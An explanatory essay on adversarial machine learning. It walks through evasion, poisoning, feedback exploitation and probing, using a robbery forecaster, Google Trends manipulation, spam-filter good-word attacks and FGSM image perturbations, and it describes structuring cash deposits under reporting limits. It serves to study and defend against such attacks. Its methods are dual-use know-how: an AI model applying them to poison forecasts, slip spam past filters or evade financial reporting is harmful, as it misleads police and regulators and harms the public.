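# Attacks on adaptive predictive models through their input data

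## What does it mean to attack a prediction through its data?

A predictive model uses data to estimate something not yet known, such as whether an email is spam or how many robberies a district will see next week. Many of these models take their data from the public, and some keep learning from it while in use. Anyone who can supply some of the data can therefore influence the predictions, and may do so deliberately. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. The field developed around spam filters and intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer network for break-ins) because those models had opponents from the start, but crime forecasts have potential opponents too.

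### A forecaster of weekly robberies

Suppose a police department wants to know each Monday how many robberies to expect in a district that week. Its analyst writes down a formula:

forecast = a + b × r + c × s

Here the inputs are r, the average number of recorded robberies per week over the past four weeks, and s, the number of tips about suspicious behaviour that the public sent in last week. A model could also use other inputs, such as the weather or how often people nearby search the web for certain phrases. The numbers a, b and c are the parameters. To set them, the analyst takes old records that give r, s and the number of robberies that followed for each week, and has a computer look for the values of a, b and c that bring the forecasts closest to what happened. This search is called training, or fitting, and each repetition of it on updated data is called a refit.

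Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the general version of this as

f* = argmin over f in F of Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the inputs on record, the yᵢ are the true answers, F is the set of formulas under consideration, and ℓ is a loss function, which puts a number on each error. A common choice for ℓ is the squared difference between forecast and truth.

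Minimising past errors is a good way to avoid future ones only if the future resembles the past. This assumption is called stationarity, and it means that the data a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that real data often violate stationarity even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control over the training data or the data in use can easily break it.

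Suppose fitting gives a = 2, b = 0.7 and c = 0.1. A district with an average of 10 robberies and 20 tips then has a forecast of 2 + 7 + 2 = 11. Suppose also that the department sends extra patrols whenever the forecast reaches 12.

### Four degrees of adaptivity

The department could run its forecasts in at least four ways, which differ in how far new data can change the procedure itself.

1. **A hand-written rule.** An experienced sergeant decides that a district gets extra patrols after any week with ten robberies. Nobody fits anything.
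2. **A model fitted once.** The analyst fits a, b and c before the system goes into use and then freezes them. New values of r and s arrive every Monday, but the formula that takes them in stays the same.
3. **A model refitted on a schedule.** On the first of each month the analyst refits the formula on the latest two years of records. Those two years are the training window, and a week that falls out of it has no further effect on the parameters.
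4. **A model updated with every data point.** As soon as a week's true count comes in, the program nudges a, b and c so as to shrink the latest error. This is the purest form of what the literature calls online learning.

A fixed rule does not change in response to data that arrives after deployment, so the sergeant's rule and the frozen formula are both fixed. Such data changes an adaptive model's parameters or stored memory. The frozen formula's forecasts go up and down with the news, but the formula is still fixed because the same r and s will produce the same forecast in any year. Either adaptive model may produce different forecasts from the same r and s in different years.

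Intrusion detection shows why adaptive models are useful. According to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues, experts used to write rules describing normal traffic and break-ins, but these rules often missed new kinds of break-in. Learning from data was proposed as a solution, but the paper warns that someone may deliberately mis-train the detector.

### What the attacker changes

Evasion means changing an input so that an existing model gives the prediction the attacker wants. Raising a forecast works the same way as lowering it, so both count as evasion, even though the word suggests slipping past a detector. If someone sends ten false tips about the example district, s goes from 20 to 30, the forecast reaches 12 and the patrols arrive. The model's parameters don't change, and if the false tips stop, the forecast falls back to 11 the week after.

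Data poisoning means supplying data that the model will learn from, in order to change its parameters. An attacker could send false tips during many weeks with few robberies. This weakens the link between tips and robberies in the records, so the next refit gives a smaller c. Suppose c drops to 0.02 while a and b stay the same. A later week with 60 genuine tips then gets a forecast of 10.2 instead of the 15 that the old parameters would have given, and no extra patrols go out. The attacker does not need to do anything that week. A backdoor is a special case of poisoning in which the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

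Feedback exploitation takes advantage of the way predictions can influence which data the model receives next. Officers on extra patrol may record robberies that no victim would have reported. If an attacker lowers one forecast and the patrols stay away, some robberies go unrecorded, r is lower than it should be, and the next forecast is lower as well. The attack changes future data that the department collects itself. It works even without a refit, because the frozen formula takes r as an input, but with a refit the distorted record also affects the parameters.

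An attacker can also probe a model by sending inputs and watching the outputs to learn how it decides. Probing changes none of the things described above, and attackers usually do it to prepare for something else. The work required depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. Barreno and colleagues (2006) note that an attacker who knows nothing about the shape of the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm may need only a few. The robbery formula is an extreme case. An attacker who knows the form of the equation could find its three unknowns, a, b and c, without sending any inputs. Three published forecasts with different enough values of r and s determine them exactly, if the department does not round.

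The same act can belong under two of these headings. The ten false tips raise this week's forecast, and if the department keeps them on file, they also enter the next refit. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a similar case in detectors that learn online, where hostile traffic that gets through also trains the detector to classify such traffic as legitimate. The survey classifies this as evasion because the poisoning is usually a by-product and would only succeed if the evasion did. That seems right for a detector that learns from what it lets through, but less clearly so for a forecaster that learns from every week on record, because false tips can shift c even if they never move a forecast past the threshold.

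### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

Whether someone can attack a model depends on who the attacker is. Security researchers therefore write down a threat model, which is a profile of the attacker. For attacks through data, four items in this profile matter most.

The goal is the error that the attacker wants. A burglar may want one district to look quiet this Friday. A political opponent of the police chief may accept any errors, as long as there are enough to discredit the system.

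Attackers differ in how much they know about the model and its training data. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows both in full. In a black-box attack, she knows little or nothing about them and may only be able to query the model. Gray-box attacks lie in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they show how bad the worst case is. Barreno and colleagues (2010) also prefer to overestimate the attacker, so they assume that she knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, something about the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, also considers whether the attacker knows in advance the exact inputs that the model should get wrong. Some poisoning attacks require this knowledge, and to use one, the burglar would have to guess what r and s will be on the Friday in question.

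Access describes which data the attacker can affect, and how. Someone with a telephone can add tips but cannot alter other people's tips. The true answers, which researchers call labels, are often harder for an attacker to affect than the inputs. In the robbery example, the label is the recorded number of robberies, so an attacker who files false robbery reports partly controls the labels, while one who only sends tips does not.

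The attack budget is how many inputs, accounts or data points the attacker controls, or what share of the total. The same budget can be large for one purpose and small for another. For evasion, the ten tips are enough, because the forecast is 1 short of the threshold and each tip adds 0.1. For poisoning, the share of the training window matters. Two years of records for one district cover 104 weeks, so ten extra tips in one week will barely move c. The interesting cases lie between such a small share and arbitrary control over all of the training data, where Barreno and colleagues find it hard to see how a model could learn anything useful.

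### Two vocabularies

Most later work builds on a classification from the same two papers by Barreno and colleagues. It first distinguishes attacks by their influence. A *causative* attack alters the training process through the training data. An *exploratory* attack targets the trained model without altering training, and includes both evasion and probing. The 2010 paper models both as games. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning procedure and the attacker chooses how to generate the data that the trained model will be applied to. In the causative game, the attacker also chooses how to manipulate the training data. Either game can be repeated, with both players remembering the earlier rounds, and this repeated version is the one that fits a regularly refitted model.

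The second distinction is the kind of error the attack causes. An *integrity* attack aims for missed detections (false negatives), so that something harmful gets through. An *availability* attack stops the system from doing its ordinary job, usually through false alarms (false positives), as when a merchant gets a rival's customers blocked as intruders. The definition was slightly different in the 2006 paper, where an availability attack was one that caused so many errors of both kinds that the system became effectively unusable. The third distinction is how specific the attack is, ranging from *targeted* attacks on one particular case to *indiscriminate* attacks on a broad class. Together, the three distinctions give eight types of attack. These types were defined for models that sort inputs into two classes, but they also apply to the robbery forecaster because the patrol threshold turns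 each forecast into an alarm or no alarm.

The current reference vocabulary comes from AI 100-2, a document published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the present edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, partly to reconcile competing terminologies. They classify attacks on predictive models by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. The attacker's goal can be availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise, which means extracting confidential information about the model or its training data. Of the six capabilities, three bear most directly on attacks through data: control of training data, control of the inputs in use (NIST's "testing data control") and query access, which probing requires. A fourth,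 "label limit", marks attackers who cannot set the labels. The other two, control of the model's parameters and control of its source code, require more than supplying data.

The NIST scheme keeps the words "integrity" and "availability" but changes their meanings. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as any case in which the attacker makes the model produce the predictions she wants, and an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to the system. A false alarm that someone has engineered in one chosen district is therefore an availability attack under the 2010 definitions and an integrity violation under the 2025 ones. Four attacks on the robbery forecaster would be classified as follows.

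| What the attacker does | Barreno and colleagues (2010) | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends ten false tips to bring patrols to one district this week | Exploratory, availability, targeted | Evasion; integrity violation |
| Talks residents out of sending tips, so that one district gets no patrols this week | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Evasion; integrity violation |
| Sends false tips in quiet weeks until refits shrink c and later surges of tips bring no patrols | Causative, integrity, indiscriminate | Data poisoning; integrity violation |
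| Files false robbery reports everywhere until the forecasts are useless | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Data poisoning; availability breakdown |

Sources differ on how to classify probing. Barreno and colleagues treat it as a technique within exploratory attacks, and NIST treats it as a use of query access. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey, describes attacks on confidentiality as a way for an attacker with limited knowledge to learn more about the model. The NIST index of attacks on predictive models has no entry for feedback exploitation. On the older axes, feedback exploitation would presumably count as causative whenever a refit includes data that the attacker has steered.

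A further difficulty is that adaptive models have no clear split between training and deployment, as a model fitted once and then frozen does. A model that updates with every data point uses this week's input to make a prediction on Monday, and by the following Monday it has learned from that input.

### Attackers, other people and drift

Many people change their behaviour because of a forecast without attacking it. A shopkeeper who hears that the robbery forecast for her district is high may close an hour early. If this prevents a robbery, the forecast turns out too high, and the model is next refitted on data from a week that the forecast helped to shape. She is not an attacker, though, because she and the police both want to prevent robberies. Barreno and colleagues (2010) assign the attacker and the defender each a cost for every possible outcome, and note that the two would not be adversaries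 if their goals were aligned.

Opposed goals alone probably don't make someone an attacker. A robber who sees patrols in one district and goes to another has goals opposed to the police's, but he is reacting to the patrols, and the resulting records are accurate. It seems better to reserve "attacker" for someone who also chooses her actions for their effect on the model. By that standard, a gang that timed real robberies to distort the next refit would be attacking the forecaster, even though every record was accurate.

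Drift is real change over time in the thing being predicted, with no attacker involved. A new train station opens, or people stop carrying cash, and the old parameters no longer fit. Drift is the main reason to refit a model, because a formula that is never refitted gets worse as conditions change. The shopkeeper, the gang and the train station can all make recent weeks look different from older ones, and the data don't show whether anyone intended the change. A department that wants its forecasts to follow drift has to let new data move the parameters, and some of those data may come from an attacker. Barreno and colleagues (2006) describe this problem in online learning, which copes with long-term change but also gives an adversary the chance to shape how the model changes, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice.

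An attacker can already evade or probe the sergeant's rule, and someone may have poisoned the frozen formula before its only fit. The question is therefore how much each further degree of adaptivity adds to what an attacker can do with a given budget and amount of knowledge.

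## Could crafted search queries shift a crime forecast?

Anyone with a telephone can add to the tips used in the robbery formula. Web searches are even easier to add to, because a searcher never has to speak to the police. Several researchers have tried to forecast crime from these searches. In the most detailed example, *Exploring crime patterns in Mexico City* (Piña-García and Ramírez-Ramírez, 2019) forecasts the number of reported crimes one week ahead from past crime counts and the popularity of three search terms.

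### A forecast refitted every week

The researchers had police records of 132,692 offences from January 2013 to September 2016, in 13 categories ranging from homicide to robbery in the subway. They also downloaded Google Trends data on eight Spanish words for the same period. Google Trends is a free service that shows how popular a search term has been over time and in different places. They then used the LASSO, a form of regression that drops inputs which contribute too little, to cut the list to three words: "denuncia" (crime report), "robo" (theft) and "asesinato" (murder).

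Their model for one type of crime is

Yₜ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + Σ φᵢYₜ₋ᵢ + Σ ψⱼvₜ₋ⱼ + vₜ

where Yₜ is the number of crimes in week t and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the previous week's scores for the three words. The first sum runs over the p most recent crime counts. The second runs over the q most recent errors, each v being the part of a week's count that the model failed to predict. (In about half of the fitted models, Y is the change since the week before rather than the count itself.) Statisticians call this an ARIMAX model.

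Every week, for each type of crime, Piña-García and Ramírez-Ramírez reselected p and q and re-estimated the coefficients on all the data up to the previous week. They did this to track changes in crime and in its relation to the searches. From week 11 to week 196, they fitted 2,418 models, 186 for each of the 13 crimes. The training window only grows, from ten weeks for the first forecast to 195 for the last, so a week of bad data never drops out but counts for less as more weeks are added.

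All of this was done on old records. The two researchers suggest that the police could use the results, but do not report that the police did so. If a department ran such a model, an attacker who had read the paper would know the form of the equation, the refit schedule and the three words to search for, but not the coefficients, which the paper does not list. The paper is also unclear about whether the three words stay the same. The researchers assume in one place that the words remain informative throughout, but write in another that they chose the search series weekly. If the choice is weekly, an attacker might be able to get a word into or out of the model.

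### How little the searches added

The attacker's influence depends on how much weight the model gives to the searches, and there is little evidence that it should give them much. Piña-García and Ramírez-Ramírez themselves describe the pairwise correlations between the search series and the crime counts as almost negligible.

They also fitted the model without search data and compared the two versions by coverage, the share of weeks in which the true count falls within the forecast's range. An 80% range should have 80% coverage. For robbery in the subway, the model with search data had only 66.67% coverage, an error of about 13 percentage points. The averages over all 13 crimes follow.

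| Declared coverage | Mean error with searches | Mean error without searches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.796 points | 4.507 points |
| 95% | 2.933 points | 1.873 points |

Adding the searches improved the 80% ranges by about 0.7 points but worsened the 95% ranges by about 1.1. (The paper's crime-by-crime percentages average to slightly larger errors for the model with searches, about 4.0 and 3.1, but the pattern is the same.) Coverage measures whether the ranges have the right width, not how close the central forecast comes to the truth, and the paper does not compare the two versions' central forecasts. The researchers conclude that Google Trends is a valid predictor of crime, which seems to me a stronger claim than these numbers support.

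Evidence from other work on searches and crime is also mixed. *Conspiracy to Commit* (2025) tests whether searches for 36 conspiracy theories could predict hate crimes in Michigan between 2015 and 2019. Searches for a few of the theories improved the predictions, with a delay of two to three weeks, but most showed no clear connection.

A model that gives searches almost no weight is hard to attack through searches. The Mexico City model may have been more vulnerable in its early refits, which estimated at least three search coefficients from only a few weeks of data, so some of them may have been large by chance. But an attacker would have had trouble exploiting them, because she could not tell which were large or whether more searches would raise or lower a given forecast.

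### An invented index under attack

To see what an attack could do where searches matter more, take a city with one search index and one weekly crime count. The numbers are invented. The department has ten weeks of records. In five of them the index was 30 and there were 95 crimes, and in the other five it was 50 and there were 105. A rise of 20 in the index goes with 10 more crimes, so the fitted formula is

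forecast = 80 + 0.5 × index

Suppose that 4,000 searches a week produce an index of 40, at 100 searches per point, and a forecast of 100. An attacker who adds 3,000 searches raises the index to 70 and the forecast to 115. If the department sends extra patrols when the forecast reaches 110, it sends them needlessly. This is evasion, and it works equally well on a fixed formula and on an adaptive model that has not yet been trained on the added searches.

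The two diverge when she continues. Suppose she does the same for five weeks while crime stays at 100, and the department refits every week on all its data.

| Weeks of false searches on record | Refitted slope | Forecast at an index of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 115 |
| 1 | 0.275 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 105 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 103.8 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 103 |
| 5 | 0.125 | 102.5 |

The adaptive model gives no more false alarms after the first, because the first refit makes more than half of the eventual reduction in the slope. The frozen formula gives a false alarm in all five weeks and would continue to for as long as she paid for the searches.

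Suppose the attacker leaves and a real surge follows, with 7,000 searches and 115 crimes. The frozen formula forecasts 115 crimes, so the department sends out patrols, but the adaptive model forecasts 102.5, which is too low to trigger them. Adding that week to the records brings the slope back only to 0.18. An attacker who wanted false alarms would therefore do better against the frozen formula, but this attack could make only the adaptive model miss a real surge.

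The short history makes the damage look worse than it would usually be. With 190 clean weeks instead of ten, in the same proportions, five weeks of false searches cut the slope only to about 0.41. The attacker could compensate by adding more false weeks or making them more extreme. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, includes an attack that needs only limited knowledge of how the defender trains the model. The attacker in the example needs even less knowledge, because she can flatten the slope without knowing what it is.

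### What happens to 3,000 searches in Google Trends

The example assumes that the index counts every one of the 3,000 extra searches. Google Trends calculates its index differently, in ways that mostly make the attack harder.

According to Google, Trends eliminates repeated searches by the same person over a short period. Google does not explain how it recognises the same person or how long the period is, but 3,000 searches would presumably require about 3,000 people or devices, or a smaller number searching repeatedly over the week. Google also filters what it calls irregular activity, such as automated searches.

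In rare cases, Google deliberately leaves searches in Trends that it has identified as irregular, because filtering them out would alert the people behind them. An earlier version of the same Google page added that alerting them would make it harder to keep such activity out of other Google products, where accurate search data matter more. The policy is sensible for a search company, but it means that a police department using Trends could receive data that Google knew to be irregular.

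Moon and Barlev's *Google Search Data for Psychological Scientists* explains that the index measures relative search volume. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, gives the highest point in the requested period a score of 100, and scales the other points in proportion. Neither the department nor the attacker can therefore tell how many searches a score represents. The attacker would need 75% more searches to raise a score from 40 to 70, but she could not look up whether that meant 3,000 or 300,000.

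The scaling also lets a single false week do lasting damage to a fixed formula, which could not happen in the simple example. Suppose the highest week on record had 10,000 searches, and the attacker produces a week with 20,000. When the department next downloads the series, the false week has a score of 100 and every other score has halved. An ordinary week with 4,000 searches now scores 20 instead of 40, and the frozen formula forecasts 90 crimes instead of 100. A real surge to 7,000 searches scores 35, for a forecast of 97.5 instead of 115. This lasts until the false week falls outside the period that the department requests. Refitting the formula on the new download avoids most of the problem, because halving the scores doubles the slope, although the false week would still flatten the slope as described above. An analyst who compared the new download with the old one would notice the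 change at once. The attack would not work on the interface that Google has offered to a limited group of developers for testing, which does not rescale the data from 0 to 100.

Google Trends works from a random sample of searches, and Google draws a new one each day. False searches are as likely to enter the sample as real ones, so sampling alone does not protect against them, but it does add noise. The noise is worst in series with many zeros, which appear when too few people searched for a term to pass Google's privacy threshold. Moon and Barlev downloaded the same series on six different days and measured how well the downloads agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. Series without zeros averaged 0.95, those with up to 10% zeros averaged 0.73, and those with more than 50% averaged 0.06, which makes them useless. An attacker could most easily inflate rare terms in small places, but a competent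 analyst would not use such unreliable data. Common terms in large cities give reliable data, but her false searches would have to compete with a great many real ones.

Geography also limits her, because Google offers Trends data only down to the level of cities, while police send patrols to districts or streets. False searches for "robo" in Mexico City could therefore at most change the forecast for the whole city, which has more than 20 million inhabitants according to Piña-García and Ramírez-Ramírez.

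Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025), in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences*, emailed Google to ask about its sampling procedure and received no answer. They reviewed 360 studies that used Trends and found that the large majority did not check whether their data were reliable across samples. They also point out that news coverage and other events affect searches, and that Trends doesn't show why anyone searched. This suggests that an attacker could spread a frightening story about a murder, which would be cheaper than hiring 3,000 people. The story could get real people to search for it, each from their own device, and filters for automated or repeated searches should not catch them.

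### Pranks on the trends list

People have manipulated Google's search statistics at least a few times, but these cases don't show how much an index would move. In July 2008 a swastika reached the top of Hot Trends, a list of the 100 terms Americans were searching for most intensely. The Los Angeles Times' *Rise and fall of the Googled swastika* traced it to 4chan, a message board where someone had apparently posted the code for the symbol and told others to search for it. A regular user said hundreds or even thousands of people tried it, most out of curiosity. The newspaper could not verify this because 4chan did not keep its posts, but Google also attributed the searches to a popular bulletin board.

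CBS News' *Google Probing Possible Google Trends Hack* reports that an insult to Google, written backwards, appeared on the list a week later, and that a racist phrase followed later. The Irish Times' *Spinning a new web* attributes several such takeovers to 4chan and notes that trying to make a search popular is not illegal.

These pranks succeeded under easy conditions. Hardly anyone normally searches for the code of a swastika, so a burst of perhaps a thousand searches stood out, and the list ranked terms by short bursts. The same thousand people would probably not visibly change a weekly score for a common word like "robo". The pranks are also old, and Google may have improved its filters since. Still, they show that an attacker can recruit enough separate people to get past a filter for repeated searches, and she may also be able to pay them. Pandaily's *Baidu Subsidiary Receives Compensation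 in Click Farming Lawsuit* reports that a Beijing court held a Chinese company liable for interfering with the search engine Baidu. The company had advertised for people to complete clicking tasks, though the target was the ranking of search results rather than an index of searches.

None of these reports includes a measurement of how far a given number of searches moved a Trends series. Without one, it is hard to say whether the attack in the example would cost a few hundred dollars or be impractical for almost everyone.

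### Google Flu Trends and the red team

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a search-based forecast going wrong. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and selected 45 terms for their model. They updated the model in 2009 and then changed it little until October 2013, so for most of that time it was close to a fixed rule. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, at times more than double the official figure.

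In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer and colleagues (2014) wrote that media panic about flu may have contributed to the overestimates in one season but could not account for two years of them. They thought it more likely that Google's changes to its search service had altered what people searched for. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase searches for flu without any increase in illness. Lazer and colleagues call this a "blue team" problem, meaning that the company that produces the data changes the process that generates them.

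"The Parable of Google Flu" defines a "red team" attack as one in which the people being observed manipulate the data for their own ends. It warns researchers to expect such attacks, and cites campaigns and companies that worked to make a candidate or product trend on Twitter because they knew journalists were watching. As such monitoring improves, the paper adds, manipulating it will become more tempting. The paper also remarks, without testing the claim, that manipulation did not appear to be an issue in Google Flu Trends. Changes to Google's search engine do seem sufficient to explain much of the error, however.

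Their proposed remedy was to combine Google Flu Trends with a simple projection from older official data, and to correct continually for recent errors. The mean absolute error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends alone, 0.311 for the projection alone, and 0.232 for the corrected combination. Searches were useful as long as someone kept adjusting their weight. The Mexico City search data probably needed similar care, since Hölzl and colleagues reproduce a notice from Google that it improved its data collection from 1 January 2016, nine months before the crime records end. But continual correction also allowed five weeks of false searches to flatten the slope in the invented example.

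### What police forecasts use

No deployed police system appears to use search queries in its forecasts, and crafted queries matter little to a department whose forecasts don't use them. Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*, a 2016 survey of American systems, describes historical crime data as the main input, with some systems adding factors such as the weather or distance to liquor stores. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists "crime statistics" as the input of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crimes will happen. Vendors do not always publish all their programs' inputs, so one could use searches.

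There also seems to be no documented case of anyone shifting a police forecast with crafted searches. This is only weak evidence that it would be difficult, because few forecasts could be affected. An attacker targeting the systems in use would do better to file false crime reports, which go directly into the records that the models learn from. The attacker might not need to probe the systems either, because their predictions are sometimes exposed. The news site Gizmodo found a large set of PredPol's predictions on the open web, and The Markup (2021) analysed them.

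Forecasts about areas are easy to confuse with suspicion of a particular person, though some police departments have also made forecasts about named people. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Chicago police put about 400 people on a "heat list" based on arrests and location, and officers visited one man on it who had no violent criminal record. The Markup reports that deputies in Pasco County, Florida, checked on people on a similar list more than 12,500 times. Neither account mentions web searches as an input.

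Google Trends could not supply such a list, because Google removes identities, groups searches together and shows a zero for terms that very few people use. A person who searches for "robo" in Mexico City only adds a tiny amount to a city-wide score. To suspect her because of her searches, the police would need her own search history, from her device or from the search company. An attacker could try to frame her by planting searches in that history, but this would fabricate evidence against one person and leave the forecast for her city practically unchanged.

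## What can an attacker do to a rule or model that never changes?

In the invented search example, the frozen formula gave a false alarm every week the attacker paid for. A trick that works once against a fixed rule keeps working, so an attacker has good reason to look for one carefully. How long that takes depends mainly on how much of the rule is public and how many inputs the rule uses.

### A published limit

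American banks must file a report with FinCEN, the financial crimes unit of the US Treasury, for cash transactions of more than $10,000. Someone with $45,000 in cash who wants to avoid a report can make five deposits of $9,000 on different days, which lawyers call structuring.

The rule treats these deposits the same as those of a shop that takes in $9,000 a day, so the law depends on the depositor's intent. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it illegal to cause a bank to fail to file a report if the purpose is to evade the requirement. FindLaw's copy of the section gives the penalty as up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, such as a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. Catching offenders requires looking beyond single deposits, and banks file separate reports on activity that seems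 suspicious.

The limit stays the same until its owner changes it. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes a September 2026 order that lowers the limit to $1,000 for currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. The person with $45,000 would need 46 transactions there to stay below the limit. FinCEN seems to expect such attempts, since it encourages businesses to report transactions that look designed to avoid the new limit. In the same month, PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks. An attacker could learn of either change from the news and adjust to it.

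### Finding a hidden limit

Suppose instead that a bank keeps its limit secret. The limit lies between $0 and $10,000, and the attacker can tell after each deposit whether it set off an alarm. She first deposits $5,000. If nothing happens, the limit is higher, and she tries $7,500. If that sets off the alarm, she tries $6,250. Each deposit halves the range, so ten deposits narrow it to $10,000 / 2¹⁰ ≈ $9.77, and twenty narrow it to less than a cent. In general, she needs log₂(R/d) queries, rounded up, to narrow a range R down to a width d.

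Secrecy alone therefore does little to protect a single threshold. It helps much more if the attacker can tolerate only a few alarms, because the halving search may set off several. If she can tolerate only one, she has to work her way up from the bottom in steps of $10, which could take 999 deposits. If she can tolerate two, 45 deposits are enough. She starts with a step of $450 and makes each further step $10 smaller until she sets off the first alarm, then works up through the last gap in steps of $10.

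Both searches also work only if the limit stays the same. If the bank changed it halfway through, some of the earlier answers would be wrong.

### Models with many inputs

The patrol rule in the robbery example is a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold T:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how an attacker can evade such a classifier by probing if she knows that it is linear but does not know its weights. They do not require her to reconstruct the model. She only has to find the cheapest input that passes, with the cost of an input x defined as

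a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the input the attacker would most like to send, such as the most persuasive version of a spam email, and aᵢ measures how much she minds changing its i-th feature by one unit.

If the features can take any value, the attacker starts with one input that the model flags and one that it does not. She turns one into the other, one feature at a time, until the model's answer flips. The last feature she changed must have some weight, and a binary search along it brings her close to the boundary. She then varies each of the other features until the answer flips again, which shows its weight relative to the first. If each feature carries a penalty for the attacker per unit of change, the evasion with the lowest total penalty changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty. Lowd and Meek prove that this method gets her as close to the minimum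 penalty as she likes, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

In the robbery formula, a false tip adds 0.1 to the forecast, while a false robbery report adds 0.25 to the four-week average and therefore 0.175 to the forecast. If a report takes twice as much effort as a tip, tips raise the forecast more for the same effort, and an attacker who wants patrols would do best to send only tips. Learning this by probing would be slow, because the attacker sees only once a week whether patrols come to each district. Probing a spam filter is faster, because the attacker gets a result for every email sent to a test account.

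But a word is either in an email or not, so the attacker can't use a halving search. Lowd and Meek show that even finding out whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The attacker can instead start with a legitimate email, which differs from her spam in many words, and undo the differences one by one as long as the message still passes. She also tries replacing two differences with one. When neither step works any more, the message has at most twice as many changes from her spam as it needs to pass.

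To test this, the researchers trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes, which sets each word's weight by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate email. The other used maximum entropy, a form of logistic regression that adjusts all the weights together. A simulated attacker who chose from the 1,000 most common English words in the data needed a median of 34 changed words and about 25,000 queries against naive Bayes, and 12 words and 10,000 queries against maximum entropy. A dictionary of 23,000 words reduced the changes to 23 and 10 words, respectively, but raised the queries to 261,000 and 119,000. These medians leave out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the filter's answer. In those runs, the attacker could probably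 have started again from a different pair of emails.

### Innocent words in spam

Ten thousand queries are a lot for a single message. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek looked for words that help any spam get through, so that a spammer can find the words once and use them in millions of messages.

An attacker who cannot query the filter has to guess which words will get spam through. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers had already used so many of them that they had become a sign of spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. An attacker who can query the filter can construct a message that it only just blocks, then add one dictionary word at a time. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. In a longer version of the attack, she also adds words typical of spam and keeps the good words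 that outweigh them.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Best good words found | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

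The top row somewhat overstates the attacker's success, since it uses the best of four collections of English text for each filter. With the collection that took 112 words against naive Bayes, she needed 735 against maximum entropy, and without queries she would not know which collection to pick.

On ordinary email, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But an attacker who could probe the filters needed far fewer words to get spam past the maximum entropy one, because some of its weights were very large. One feature supplied 63% of what the median blocked spam needed to pass, while the most helpful feature in the naive Bayes filter supplied 13%. A department that chose between forecasting models by their accuracy on past records could likewise pick the one that is easier to attack.

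The number of queries worth making depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for a campaign of 10 million emails, while 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. A list of good words is valuable only while the filter's weights stay the same. Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy they found, and a frozen filter is never retrained. Spam filters have changed a great deal since 2005, so the word counts don't apply to today's filters, but the method should work on any linear filter that an attacker can query freely.

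### Small changes to images

Photographs have many more inputs than emails. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 255. Suppose that a linear model adds them up with weights of 0.001 and −0.001. Randomly raising or lowering each number by 2 typically moves the total by less than 1, because the changes mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can instead raise every number that has a positive weight by 2 and lower every other number by 2, which moves the total by about 300. An image altered in this way to cause an error is called an adversarial example, and people can hardly see the difference.

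A neural network computes many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each. It is not linear as a whole, but over very short distances it is often close enough for the same trick to work. To train a network, researchers calculate how the loss would change with each parameter. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates how the loss would change with each input number:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

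This moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the loss. *T-VSS* (2026) lists this single-step method, called FGSM, alongside stronger ones that take many smaller steps. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker reduces the loss for that answer instead. An attacker without access to the network's parameters can craft the image on a different network, and it often works on the target too.

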